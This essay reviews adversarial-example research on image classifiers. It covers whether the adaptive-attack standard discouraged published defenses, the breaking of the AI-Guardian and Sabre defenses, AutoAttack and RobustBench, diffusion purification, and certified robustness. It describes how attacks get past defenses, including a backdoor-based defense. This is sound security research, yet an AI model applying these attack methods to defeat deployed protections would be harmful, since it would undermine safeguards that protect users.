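| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

The machine-learning figures seem to count against Eykholt and colleagues. The adaptive-attack standard grew out of studies of defenses at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so if it had made defenses nearly unpublishable, the effect should be visible there. But the surveys cite more defenses than attacks from all three. At the security conferences, attacks outnumber defenses 21 to 4, but that count also includes model theft, training-data leaks and other problems besides adversarial examples, so the split may partly reflect what security conferences publish in general.

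The computer-vision figures suggest the opposite. Most work on adversarial examples concerns images, and the surveys cite far more attack papers than defense papers from the three vision conferences. The study suggests this is because defenses against adversarial examples "often struggled to establish lasting credibility". But the choice of surveys may also have affected these ratios. One of the sixteen surveys is about black-box attacks and cites 172 attack papers and only 5 defense papers.

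Another survey, on certified robustness, shifts the total toward defenses because it cites 162 defense papers and only 19 attack papers. Before duplicates are removed, the sixteen surveys together contain 787 attack citations and 563 defense citations, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out a single survey can change this ratio substantially. It would be 1.92 to 1 without the survey of certified robustness and 1.10 to 1 without the survey of black-box attacks.

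The certified papers also weaken the argument from the machine-learning conferences, because Eykholt and colleagues complain about how defenses without proofs are treated. If many of the defense papers at ICML and NeurIPS are certified, those conferences could publish more defenses than attacks and still reject most of the empirical ones. The study doesn't separate the two types.

Five of the additional surveys are about adversarial examples. Serban, Poll and Visser's general survey from 2020 cites 45 defenses and 27 attacks. The other four, published between 2023 and 2026, cover attacks in the physical world, such as printed patterns that fool a camera. Two of these four have figures for both, and attacks outnumber defenses by 25 to 7 in one and 56 to 31 in the other. The later surveys cover a narrower subject in which attacks may always have been more common, so these figures don't show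 that defenses declined after 2020.

In the sixteen surveys, attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, about two years before researchers generally expected defenses to be tested against adaptive attacks. That standard therefore can't have started the imbalance. It could have made the imbalance worse, since the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021. However, the whole field was growing quickly in those years, and the study doesn't compare topics where reviewers were strict with topics where they were lenient. Both counts fall after 2022, probably because surveys take years to write and cite few recent papers.

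These figures also all concern citations. Survey writers choose which papers to mention, and they never see most of the papers that conferences rejected. The study acknowledges that its counts may reflect how surveys present the field more than what researchers produce. It also suggests causes other than reviewing. Companies often keep their defenses private, while university researchers publish their attacks. A working defense may also require changes to hardware or to a product already in use, whereas an attack can be a laboratory demonstration.

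### Fifty to a hundred defenses at each conference

In his February 2020 post about the thirteen defenses, Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received 50 to 100 defense papers. That makes 150 to 300 submissions in about a year. Some were probably resubmissions of papers that another conference had rejected, and Carlini doesn't explain how he made the estimate. Even so, numbers this high make it unlikely that researchers had given up on defenses two years after the ICLR 2018 study. Any loss of motivation must have come later or affected only some researchers.

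Carlini worried instead that top conferences were accepting too many broken defenses, at a rate he found "concerning". He thought it natural that many flawed defenses appeared online and never got into a conference. He blamed these acceptances partly on a shortage of qualified reviewers. With so many submissions, some defenses will go to people who have never evaluated one, and a few will get in by luck because "no one was there to strike them down".

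Whether a broken defense is published could depend partly on which reviewers it gets. Suppose half of the available reviewers can recognize a poor evaluation, and a conference sends each paper to three reviewers at random. The chance that none of the three can recognize one is $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight, so of 50 to 100 defenses, about 6 to 12 would have no qualified reviewer. The real proportion of qualified reviewers is unknown, but a conference like this would still publish several broken defenses every year even if qualified reviewers were as suspicious as Eykholt and colleagues say. Authors who complain of harsh, unpredictable rejections and attackers who see a steady supply of bad papers could therefore both be describing their experience accurately.

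Carlini also thought that authors had little reason to test their defenses properly, though he didn't accuse them of cheating. He argued that good attacks take time, and that few people will spend it trying to break a defense they have worked on for six months. If they succeed, they have only a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Eykholt and colleagues also think that authors have poor incentives, but expect them to stop working on defenses, whereas Carlini expects them to continue and test too little.

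### AI-Guardian and Sabre

IEEE S&P, one of the most prestigious security conferences, still accepted two new empirical defenses with badly flawed evaluations, one in 2023 and one in 2024.

In *AI-Guardian*, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) defended a network with a backdoor, which is normally a form of attack. A backdoor is a hidden response, trained into a network, that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model's owner adds a secret trigger to every incoming image, which makes the network answer with a scrambled label that the owner translates back into the correct one. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger should find it difficult to predict how the network will respond. Zhu and colleagues reported that AI-Guardian reduced the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.9%. They acknowledged that the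 defense had no theoretical guarantee and that the owner had to keep the trigger secret.

To show that the trigger would stay secret, AI-Guardian's designers tried existing methods for detecting backdoors and for reconstructing a model's training inputs, and neither could recover it. This was a static evaluation, because those methods were not designed to find AI-Guardian's trigger. By August 2023, Carlini had designed a method that could find it. Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 breaks AI-guardian defense with natural language prompts* (2023) reported that he used the language model GPT-4 to write the code, which identified the part of the image that the trigger occupied and then produced adversarial examples that got past the defense.

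The reviewers should have noticed problems in the published figures. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that one figure shows attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when the attacker may change each pixel by 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a limit of 1 can replace the image with any other image. Another figure shows the defense resisting an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the picture, which in MNIST contains nearly all of the digit.

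Eykholt and colleagues see AI-Guardian as an argument for publishing imperfect defenses. They say it improved after publication because its designers and testers worked together to identify its risks. This might never have happened if reviewers had rejected the paper. But AI-Guardian is also evidence against their claim that defenses have to be almost perfect to get published. It appeared at IEEE S&P in 2023, so it is presumably one of the four defense papers in their count.

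The 2024 defense, by Diallo and Patras (2024), in *Sabre*, filters out some of an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classification. Carlini noticed that the paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. No classifier can achieve this. Let $g$ be a plain gray image in which every pixel is 0.5. Since the pixels of any image $x$ lie between 0 and 1,

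$$\|x-g\|_\infty \le 0.5 \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

The attacker may therefore turn every test image into the same gray square. The classifier then has to give the same answer each time, and because the ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers, it will be right about 10% of the time. The 2019 guidelines had warned of this error. Sabre's paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that their defense removes noise and so improves the image. Carlini replied that an attacker would then do better to leave the image alone, which means that the attacks in the paper were weaker than no attack.

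The cause was an error in the evaluation code, as Carlini showed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). The code calculated a substitute gradient for Sabre's filtering step. Attackers use a substitute when a step has no useful gradient, but here it hid a gradient that would have worked. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and Sabre's accuracy fell to 0%.

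Diallo and Patras responded that the code they had released was incomplete, and they published a new version. It contained an additional rounding step that the paper didn't describe. Rounding does remove the useful gradient, so this time the evaluation needed a substitute for it, but the code didn't use one. Carlini again changed one line and broke the defense. Diallo and Patras said they had a further correction. Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks to ask for it and then turned to the conference's program chairs, without success. After he published his account in May 2024, they sent new code with changes to about 300 lines, and he broke that version by disabling one line.

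Sabre remained in the conference proceedings, and the computer-science index dblp still listed it in November 2025. Its history gives less reason than AI-Guardian's to hope that publication will lead to better defenses. Diallo and Patras kept revising their defense after publication, but each new version failed, and outsiders could not examine the third one for weeks. Publishing an imperfect defense helps other researchers only if they can obtain the version its designers are defending.

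By 2024, Carlini had broken more than thirty published defenses, and he evidently expected to break more. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next defense from a top security conference. He excluded machine-learning conferences from the offer because they published too many defenses.

### Modest defenses and sweeping claims

Carlini agrees with part of the complaint. In his 2020 post he wrote that, as far as he could tell, authors could get a defense accepted only by claiming that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers that claimed robustness against a more limited attacker but never got into a conference. He wanted conferences to accept more of them, because "waiting for the one paper that solves it all isn't going to work."

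This is close to the statement by Eykholt and colleagues that a defense must be almost perfect, and it comes from the researcher who has done most to establish strict evaluation. But it is only his impression, and he doesn't name the rejected papers or say how many there were.

However, the adaptive-attack standard doesn't require sweeping claims, since the 2019 guidelines leave the choice of threat model to the authors. Reviewers who reject a paper because its threat model is narrow are therefore asking for something that the guidelines don't. (Whether the usual threat models are realistic is a separate dispute.)

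Reviewers who look for impressive results may also favor weak evaluations. Suppose two teams independently invent the same defense, with a true robust accuracy of 35%. One team attacks it for two months and reports 36%. The other runs a few standard attacks and reports 60%. A reviewer who can't judge the attacks will prefer the second paper, and the first team will learn that careful testing makes a paper harder to publish. Carlini believed that nearly every paper claiming strong results under all threat models was wrong. If so, reviewers who insisted on such claims were favoring papers that were wrong. Honest authors could then find it very hard to publish an empirical defense even while conferences accepted many, and lowering the standard of testing would not help them.

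### What data would measure the effect

Researchers would need records of both accepted and rejected papers to find out whether reviewers treated defenses more harshly. ICLR's reviews on OpenReview make this possible for one major conference, and the Ecosyste.ms data show that a simple program can collect them. No one appears to have published an analysis of how defense papers fared.

Such an analysis would have to allow for the fact that ICLR became more selective in general. The conference accepted 39.1% of submissions in 2017, before the standard took hold, and 26.5% in 2020. If $a$ stands for an acceptance rate, the relevant quantity is

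$$\big(a^{\text{def}}_{2020}-a^{\text{def}}_{2017}\big)-\big(a^{\text{all}}_{2020}-a^{\text{all}}_{2017}\big),$$

where "def" refers to empirical defenses and "all" to all submissions. The second bracket equals −12.6 percentage points. If the acceptance rate for empirical defenses had dropped by 30 points, about 17 points of that would need another explanation. Attack papers and certified defenses would be useful additional comparisons, since the popularity of the whole subject may have changed. One conference in 2017 received few defenses, so a serious study would combine several years on either side of 2018.

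The text of the reviews would help test the more specific complaint. Readers could record whether each reviewer asked for an adaptive attack and described one, and whether the authors had already tried it. The Ecosyste.ms data also track how scores changed during the reply period. If defense authors can't answer suspicions in the time available, their scores should rise less often after a reply than other authors' scores.

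Discouragement would be harder to measure, because a researcher who gives up on defenses leaves no rejected paper behind. One could compare researchers whose defense papers were narrowly rejected with those whose papers were narrowly accepted, and count how many in each group submitted another defense within three years. The same comparison in other subjects would show how much rejection discourages researchers in general. Acceptance rates alone could be misleading. If the standard persuaded researchers with weak defenses not to submit them, the remaining papers would be better on average, and the acceptance rate could rise while the number of people working on defenses fell.

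## Did the demand push researchers toward adversarial training?

Researchers who gave up on one kind of defense could turn to adversarial training, which had survived both studies of early 2018 and has dominated empirical defenses for image classifiers ever since. One explanation is that the adaptive-attack standard pushed researchers toward it. An adversarially trained network has no extra parts, so a reviewer can test it with familiar attacks and has little reason to suspect a trick. A defense with unusual parts may need weeks of custom attacks before anyone trusts it. The other explanation is that adversarial training kept working under attack when its rivals failed.

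If researchers favored adversarial training because it was easier to test, leading conferences should have published few alternatives after 2018, and careful re-evaluations should have found some of them as robust as adversarial training. If researchers favored it because it worked better, they should have kept publishing alternatives, and re-evaluations should have found those less robust. The timing doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the studies that made adaptive attacks an expected part of evaluation also showed that adversarial training withstood them.

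### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers could test an adversarially trained network without designing an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defenses poorly. They thought the field lacked a test that needed no tuning for each new defense, so they built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings.

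Two of these are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. The search begins with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. One version tries to raise cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which can fail against a very confident network. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 1,000, 600 and 200. The computer turns these into probabilities and rounds them to 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The other version therefore uses a ratio of scores:

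$$-\frac{c-w}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here $c$ is the score of the correct class, $w$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example the loss is −400/800, or −0.5, and dividing every score by 100 would not change it. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

Of the other two attacks, FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake, without using gradients. The leaderboard RobustBench runs the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

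Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The most robust models used variants of adversarial training. Several defenses whose creators claimed to beat the state of the art were much weaker than Mądry and colleagues' original model, which kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

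Its core, the self-adjusting gradient search, was among the few attacks that consistently did best when Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. But its performance depended on the implementation. On a scale where 100% means matching the best attack at every size of change to the image, one library's version scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and another's scored 26%.

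AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some defenses that hide their gradients. It lowered the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%, still well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues had reached. RobustBench now flags any model on which Square Attack improves on the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. Adversarially trained networks rarely have this problem, so their designers can get a fairly reliable robustness estimate from a standard program, while designers of more unusual defenses have to build their own test and persuade reviewers that it was good enough.

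### What RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues made this difference a rule in RobustBench, which accepts only defenses that AutoAttack can evaluate reliably and so excludes three kinds of model.

Croce and colleagues do not allow models with zero gradients, which occur when a defense rounds the pixel values, for example. To test such a model, evaluators would need either weaker attacks that don't use gradients or a substitute gradient chosen by hand for each defense. Croce and colleagues add that they knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone.

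A model is also not allowed to use random numbers when it classifies an image. Attackers can average the gradient over many random draws, but this isn't always enough. The model may also classify the same image differently on different runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues concede that randomness can improve robustness and that some certificates depend on it.

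The remaining exclusion covers models that run an optimization loop at prediction time to adjust the image or the model itself. Computing a gradient through such a loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and evaluators usually have to combine several hand-designed losses.

Croce and colleagues admitted that these rules could cause "a potential bias in our leaderboard". They preferred reliable numbers to an open list that might drastically overestimate robustness, and they promised to lift the restrictions if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses. They named defenses that adapt at prediction time as a possible extension.

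RobustBench hasn't lifted its three exclusions, which were still listed in its website's repository in November 2025 and on its software page in May 2026. One entry, SODEF, comes close to breaking the rule about loops. SODEF placed 17th on CIFAR-10 and contains a layer that solves a differential equation numerically for each image. Two of RobustBench's founders later classed it with the defenses that adapt at prediction time.

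A leaderboard can affect which work looks successful, even though it can't stop a conference from accepting a paper. By 2021, other papers cited RobustBench as the record of the state of the art. Researchers with excluded defenses couldn't earn a place on it, however well those defenses worked.

### Data, size and method on the leaderboard

The best model of March 2021 kept 66.56% accuracy in RobustBench's main ranking, which is for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best entries of 2023 reached 70.69% and 71.07%, and one from 2024 reached 73.71%, the highest on the list that Croce and colleagues published with their software. The newest papers on that list date from 2024, so later models may be missing.

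Most of the progress seems to have come from more training images and larger networks. Some papers have several submitted models that differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them shows roughly how much each change contributed. In the network names, the first number is the layer count and the second is a width factor.

| What changed | Models compared | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training images | One 2020 method, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% to 65.87% |
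| Larger network | The same 2020 method with extra images, 28-10 to 70-16 | 62.76% to 65.87% |
| Larger network | One 2023 method, 28-10 to 70-16 | 67.31% to 70.69% |
| Training method | A 2019 and a 2020 method, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% to 56.17% |

Extra images added almost 9 points, and a larger network or a better training method added about 3. The method in the last row, which disturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs, had much less effect when combined with extra images, beating the comparable 2019 model by only half a point.

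The 7-point rise after 2021 has a similar explanation. The 2021 leader and the 70.69% model of 2023 have the same network shape, so size can't account for the 4 points between them. The 2023 model trained on pictures from an improved image generator, and its paper's title attributes the gain to the generator. The 2024 leader used a larger network, but size wasn't the only cause of its success. A smaller model from the same paper, WideResNet-82-8, reached 71.59% with less than a third of the 2023 model's parameters (estimated as depth times the square of width). The leaderboard doesn't record training compute, so nobody can separate its effect from that of data using these figures alone.

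Adversarial training attracted more work partly because a team with more images and processors could expect to gain a few points of robust accuracy and could show the gain by running one program. But these gains also held up under a test that many other defenses had failed, so researchers may have chosen adversarial training because it was easy to evaluate or because it worked.

### Defenses that adapt at prediction time

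Leading conferences continued to publish defenses that RobustBench excludes, which suggests that the standard did not stop researchers from publishing alternatives. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine such defenses, which adjust either the image or the network before each answer. Six had appeared at main conferences, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

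The next table gives each defense's accuracy as its designers reported it, its accuracy after re-evaluation, and the accuracy of the same network without the defense. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, except those for the correction of inner layers, which was tested with a limit of 2/255.

| Defense | Venue | Reported | Re-evaluated | Network alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
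| SODEF, a layer that solves a differential equation | NeurIPS | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Correction of the network's inner layers | ICLR | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| Raising the loss over all classes at once | none | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary, which raises the network's confidence | AAAI | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification by a self-supervised task | ICLR | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
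| One-step purification with a helper network | none | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier, guided by a detector | ICML workshop | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversing attacks by comparing image variants | ICCV | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP, which adds noise and removes it | ICML | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

Four defenses left their networks between 1 and 5.5 points less robust. The anti-adversary made no difference because it increases the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, which can't correct a wrong answer. It does flatten the loss, which interferes with attacks that rely on confidence scores. The defenses that ended up above 50% had all started from a robust network, and their robustness came from that network.

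ADP is the exception, because it raised the robust accuracy of a network with no robustness to 33.7% without any adversarial training. That is less than half of what its designers had reported and well below the best adversarially trained networks, but it came from ADP rather than the underlying network.

Several of these papers had passed review with weak evaluations. The designers of the correction method argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues carried one out with existing techniques. Other researchers attacked the undefended network with AutoAttack and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, and the undefended networks were already robust, so most of the "attack" images in these tests were unaltered.

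These results support the view that researchers favored adversarial training because it performed better, but the study also gives some support to the claim that evaluation standards steered them toward it. The study's team, which included Croce and Hein, two of the people behind RobustBench, wrote that RobustBench's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". The team still considered adaptation at prediction time promising and published advice on testing it.

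### Diffusion purification

A stronger challenge to adversarial training came from image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their defense, DiffPure, first adds noise to the incoming image $x_a$:

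$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. With enough noise, the attacker's small changes disappear along with other fine detail. But too much noise also destroys the object in the picture, so the designer must choose $t^*$ carefully.

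ICML accepted DiffPure, a defense that needs no adversarial training. Nie and colleagues tried to meet the evaluation standard by testing it with adaptive attacks. Computing a gradient through the whole defense normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, which took too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time. They ran AutoAttack with these gradients, averaged over 20 random draws, on 512 images. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture trained without extra images.

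In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) showed that attacks on this defense had been weak because of how their gradients were computed. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They replaced it with a denoising process that had few enough steps to compute gradients through it directly. Under the same kind of gradient attack, the defense's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs. AutoAttack, the field's standard test, also overestimated the defense, leaving accuracy at 63.60% even with the better gradients.

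Later teams confirmed that the original figure was too high but disagreed about the correct one. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.88%, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports 55.96%, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 41% to 46%, depending on how the defense removed the noise. Since each attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, the lower figures are more informative where the settings match. In Lee and Kim's other tests, GDMP, another diffusion defense, fell from 76% to 24%, and DISCO, which purifies images without a diffusion model, fell from 47% to zero. For ADP they measured 33.5%, almost exactly what Croce, Gowal and colleagues had found.

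DiffPure therefore lost its lead under the per-pixel limit, but it did better under a limit on the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. When Lee and Kim set that limit to 0.5, DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy under their attack. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training images had kept 78.32%. A stronger attack might still lower DiffPure's figure, but on this evidence a defense without adversarial training roughly matched the best comparable adversarially trained network under a standard threat model.

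Purification should also help against attacks that the designer didn't anticipate. Nie and colleagues cite a network that was trained against per-pixel changes. It kept 49.0% accuracy against such changes, but only 19.2% when the limit applied to their total size and 4.8% against slight distortions of shape. DiffPure scored between 55% and 71% on all three, though Lee and Kim later found the gradients behind these figures inadequate. But DiffPure's accuracy was zero when *TARO* (2026) tested it against broad, smooth changes chosen to look natural, with no limit per pixel. The same paper proposes a new purification defense, so researchers were still working on the idea four years after DiffPure.

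### Defenses with the randomness removed

DiffPure and ADP both add random noise, which RobustBench doesn't allow. This rule would exclude good defenses if the randomness itself protects the classifier. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fixing the random seed, so that a defense used the same noise for every image.

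Replacing random noise with fixed noise made almost no difference for two of the three defenses studied. Randomized smoothing, the certified method of Cohen and colleagues, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies. A defense that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how typical an image looks, did nearly as well with fixed noise as with random noise.

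Against a gradient attack from AutoAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 88% with random noise and 67% when the defense was fully deterministic. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, although they make the stronger claim in their abstract that making a defense deterministic doesn't reduce its robustness at all.

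The 88% is far above Lee and Kim's 46.84%, so the attack was probably too weak to measure DiffPure's real robustness. Some of the 21-point gap may therefore exist only because noise disrupted the attack. An experiment by Nie and colleagues also suggests this. When they removed the randomness from the denoising stage, accuracy under AutoAttack fell 31 points, from 70.64% to 39.86%. But 39.86% is only 7 points below the 46.84% that Lee and Kim later found for the random version.

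Randomness can even help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. A deterministic defense would give the same answer every time, but a randomized defense that classifies an altered image correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt will do so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. With $p=0.95$ and 20 attempts, this is about 36%, so the attacker will probably get at least one error.

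These findings make the ban on randomness look less burdensome, because many designers could submit a version with fixed noise. DiffPure would still be hard to evaluate, because someone would have to compute gradients through a long denoising process. Lee and Kim's attack took 200 steps with 20 gradient estimates at each, or 4,000 passes through the defense per image. *ADBM* also calls reliable evaluation of such defenses computationally demanding, but worthwhile.

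### Steering or selection?

The publication record contradicts the strongest version of the claim that the demand pushed researchers toward adversarial training. Leading conferences published DiffPure and at least six defenses that adapt at prediction time, and some of these papers lacked a competent adaptive attack. Under the per-pixel limit, none of the defenses re-evaluated here matched the best adversarially trained networks unless it was built on an already robust network. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give a similar account of the whole decade in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They write that attacks already available when defenses were published were often enough to expose the flawed ones, and they blame a pursuit of benchmark numbers without rigorous testing.

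Diffusion models allow a fairly direct comparison because they have been used both to purify inputs and to support adversarial training. Purifying inputs to a WideResNet-28-10 with a diffusion model gave about 47% robust accuracy. Adversarially training a network of the same architecture with the help of images from a newer diffusion model gave 67%. A researcher who cared only about results under this threat model, and not about reviewers, would have chosen adversarial training.

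A weaker steering effect remains plausible. Researchers may have avoided purification because it was hard to test rather than because it had less potential, and comparing finished defenses can't rule this out. DiffPure's 47% is about what adversarial training achieved when Mądry and colleagues introduced it. Adversarial training then gained almost 30 points through years of work, millions of extra images and larger networks, while purification has had less time and no place on the main leaderboard. A fair trial would give both approaches the same data and computing budget and test them with equally thorough attacks.

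The choice of threat model also favored adversarial training, independently of any demand for adaptive attacks. RobustBench's exact limit is known in advance, and adversarial training prepares a network for that limit. DiffPure's result under the limit on total change suggests that a different main ranking could have made the alternatives look more competitive in 2022. There is good evidence that adversarial training earned its lead on the test most researchers used, but much weaker evidence that it would have led by as much on another.

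## Did the demand push researchers toward certified methods?

Researchers who were tired of arguing about attacks could also try to prove that no attack within the threat model would succeed. Reviewers can check such a proof, whereas with an empirical defense they have to wonder what a stronger attacker might have done. Because the proof covers every attack within the stated limit, a vague suspicion of weakness is a weak objection unless the reviewer can point to a wrong step. Reviewers may still ask whether the limit is realistic, whether the accuracy is high enough to be useful, and whether the code calculates what the proof describes.

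### Why the founders turned to proofs

The first papers on certified training cite broken defenses as their motivation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, ask "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They give two examples of defenses already broken by stronger attacks: defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, and adversarial training with a one-step attack. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, call the situation "untenable". Their ICML 2018 version adds that many of the latest ICLR defenses were broken before the reviews were complete. Randomized smoothing had a similar motivation, and Cohen and colleagues describe certified work in general as "aiming to escape this cat-and-mouse game".

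These passages give the failure of defenses as the reason and don't mention trouble with reviewers. The failures could therefore have caused both the adaptive-attack standard and the interest in proofs, without either causing the other.

Early certified work also came before researchers generally expected adaptive attacks, so that standard is unlikely to have started it. *Reluplex* (February 2017) introduced a solver that checks by exhaustive logic whether a network can violate a stated property, and tested it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Three months later, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved lower limits on the input change an attacker needs, citing the danger of brittle classifiers in safety-critical systems. Wong and Kolter first posted their method in November 2017,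 before the ICLR 2018 study that their later version cites.

### Certified training

Adversarial training only minimizes the loss that an attack happened to find. Certified training instead uses a loss that no allowed change can exceed:

$$\text{loss found by an attack} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{proved bound}$$

Raghunathan and colleagues explain that training to minimize the left-hand figure can produce a network whose loss is low only because the attack works badly on it, as happens with gradient masking. Minimizing the right-hand figure is safer because a loose bound makes the loss look worse than it is, so training moves away from networks with loose bounds.

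To find a bound, Wong and Kolter calculate the lowest and highest number that each unit of the network can receive, one layer at a time. Most units apply a rule called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This bend at zero makes the exact problem very hard, so Wong and Kolter use a more permissive rule. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU turns an input of 0 into 0, but the permissive rule allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The new problem is linear, and a single backward pass through a slightly modified network bounds its worst case. If no attack can change the network's answer under the permissive rule, none can change it under ReLU.

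For MNIST digits, with each pixel value allowed to change by 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack could raise the error rate above 35%. Their method only handled networks with one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter's method worked on deeper networks and lowered the proven limit to 5.8%. Neither method could handle ImageNet. According to Cohen and colleagues, certified training of this kind constrains a network so heavily that many of its weights become exactly zero.

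### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its proof requires no assumptions about the network. The designer takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one around it.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and take the most common answer as the prediction.
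3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the base classifier gives this answer for a random noisy copy.
4. If $p$ is above one half, calculate the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the class and 100,000 fresh copies to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound was wrong. The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

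where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its center, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this calculation. For $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. This limits the total size of the change. An attacker could use it up by moving one pixel value by 163 out of 255, or by moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 each.

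The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and if the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would suffer most from a shift $\delta$. It's one that separates the two classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the winning class keeps a probability of

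$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 would lower the probability from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. A shift of 0.64 would lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

### Certified accuracy since 2018

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) presented the first certified defense for ImageNet, adapting a theory for protecting personal data. The defense certified 16% of images at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues raised this to 49% in 2019, partly with a tighter proof, and later smoothing methods reached 57%.

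The largest gain since then came from image generators. The base classifier has to recognize very noisy pictures, which ordinary classifiers do badly. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. Both models were publicly available, and the combination certified 71.1% of images without training either one. The method removes the noise in one step, while the empirical defense DiffPure uses many small steps. Using one step is faster and also made the classifier more accurate.

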